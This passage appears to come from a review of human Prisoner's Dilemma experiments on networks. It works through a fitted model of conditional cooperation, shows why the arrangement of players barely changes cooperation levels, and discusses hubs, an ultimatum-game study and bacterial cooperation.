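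Grujić and Lenaerts' data allow a rough calculation for four neighbours. When players could see earnings, a simple linear fit puts the chance of cooperating in the next round at

0.18 + 0.027 × (number of cooperating neighbours),

plus 0.35 if the player has just cooperated. A corner member of a 2 × 2 block therefore keeps cooperating with a probability of 58 per cent, and a player with four cooperating neighbours does so with a probability of 64 per cent. A defector beside the block switches with a probability of 20 per cent. The interior of a cluster is hardly safer than its edge.

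The fit also shows why the network can become irrelevant. If a share x of all players cooperate and everyone has four neighbours, players have on average 4x cooperating neighbours, however the cooperators are arranged. The share is steady when

x = 0.18 + 0.35x + 0.027 × 4x,

or x = 0.33. This agrees with the 30 to 40 per cent in the experiment, and clustering has no effect on it. The formula leaves out the different responses of players who have just cooperated or defected, which could make the arrangement matter a little.

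*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reached the same conclusion with a fuller model. In a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment then confirmed this prediction, but cooperation also declined slowly, which the model did not predict. They attribute the decline to conditional cooperators gradually becoming defectors.

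Researchers disagree about why people behave this way. Grujić and colleagues interpret it as reciprocity, because conditional cooperators no longer rewarded cooperation when their neighbours changed every round. But in Traulsen and colleagues' data, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same moody pattern with both fixed and changing neighbours. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) attributes the pattern to aspiration learning, in which people judge their own payoff against a level they hope to reach. Its results also depended little on the network.

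A few steady cooperators did end up together. In the last part of the 13 × 13 experiment, the nine players who always or mostly cooperated had an average of 1.33 neighbours of the same type, compared with the 0.39 expected if they had been placed at random. Grujić and colleagues caution against calling this clustering when it involves so few people.

### Hubs and microbes

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did not find the predicted advantage of hubs in their experiment. Cooperation was nearly identical on both networks and showed no significant trend with degree, though there were too few hubs for a precise estimate. In the models, hubs help cooperation mainly when players compare total payoffs, but these players saw their neighbours' payoffs per link and so could not see a cooperating hub's large total. The experiment shows that unequal degrees alone were not enough to raise cooperation, but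 it did not fully test the proposed mechanism.

How people behave on a network may also depend on who occupies its hubs. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) reports experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The researchers first identified responders who strongly preferred fairness. When these people occupied well-connected positions, they encouraged their neighbours to make fairer offers. This suggests that hubs can spread prosocial behaviour, but the game has no temptation to defect against a cooperator, so the experiments do not test the critical temptation.

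Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to humans and suggest that networks may still promote cooperation among microbes, where strategies spread by reproduction instead of copying. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) cites a 2013 study by Hol and colleagues, which reported that spatial structure facilitated cooperation in a bacterial community. A close test of the theory would need to measure the payoffs and track the edges of individual clusters as they grow or shrink.
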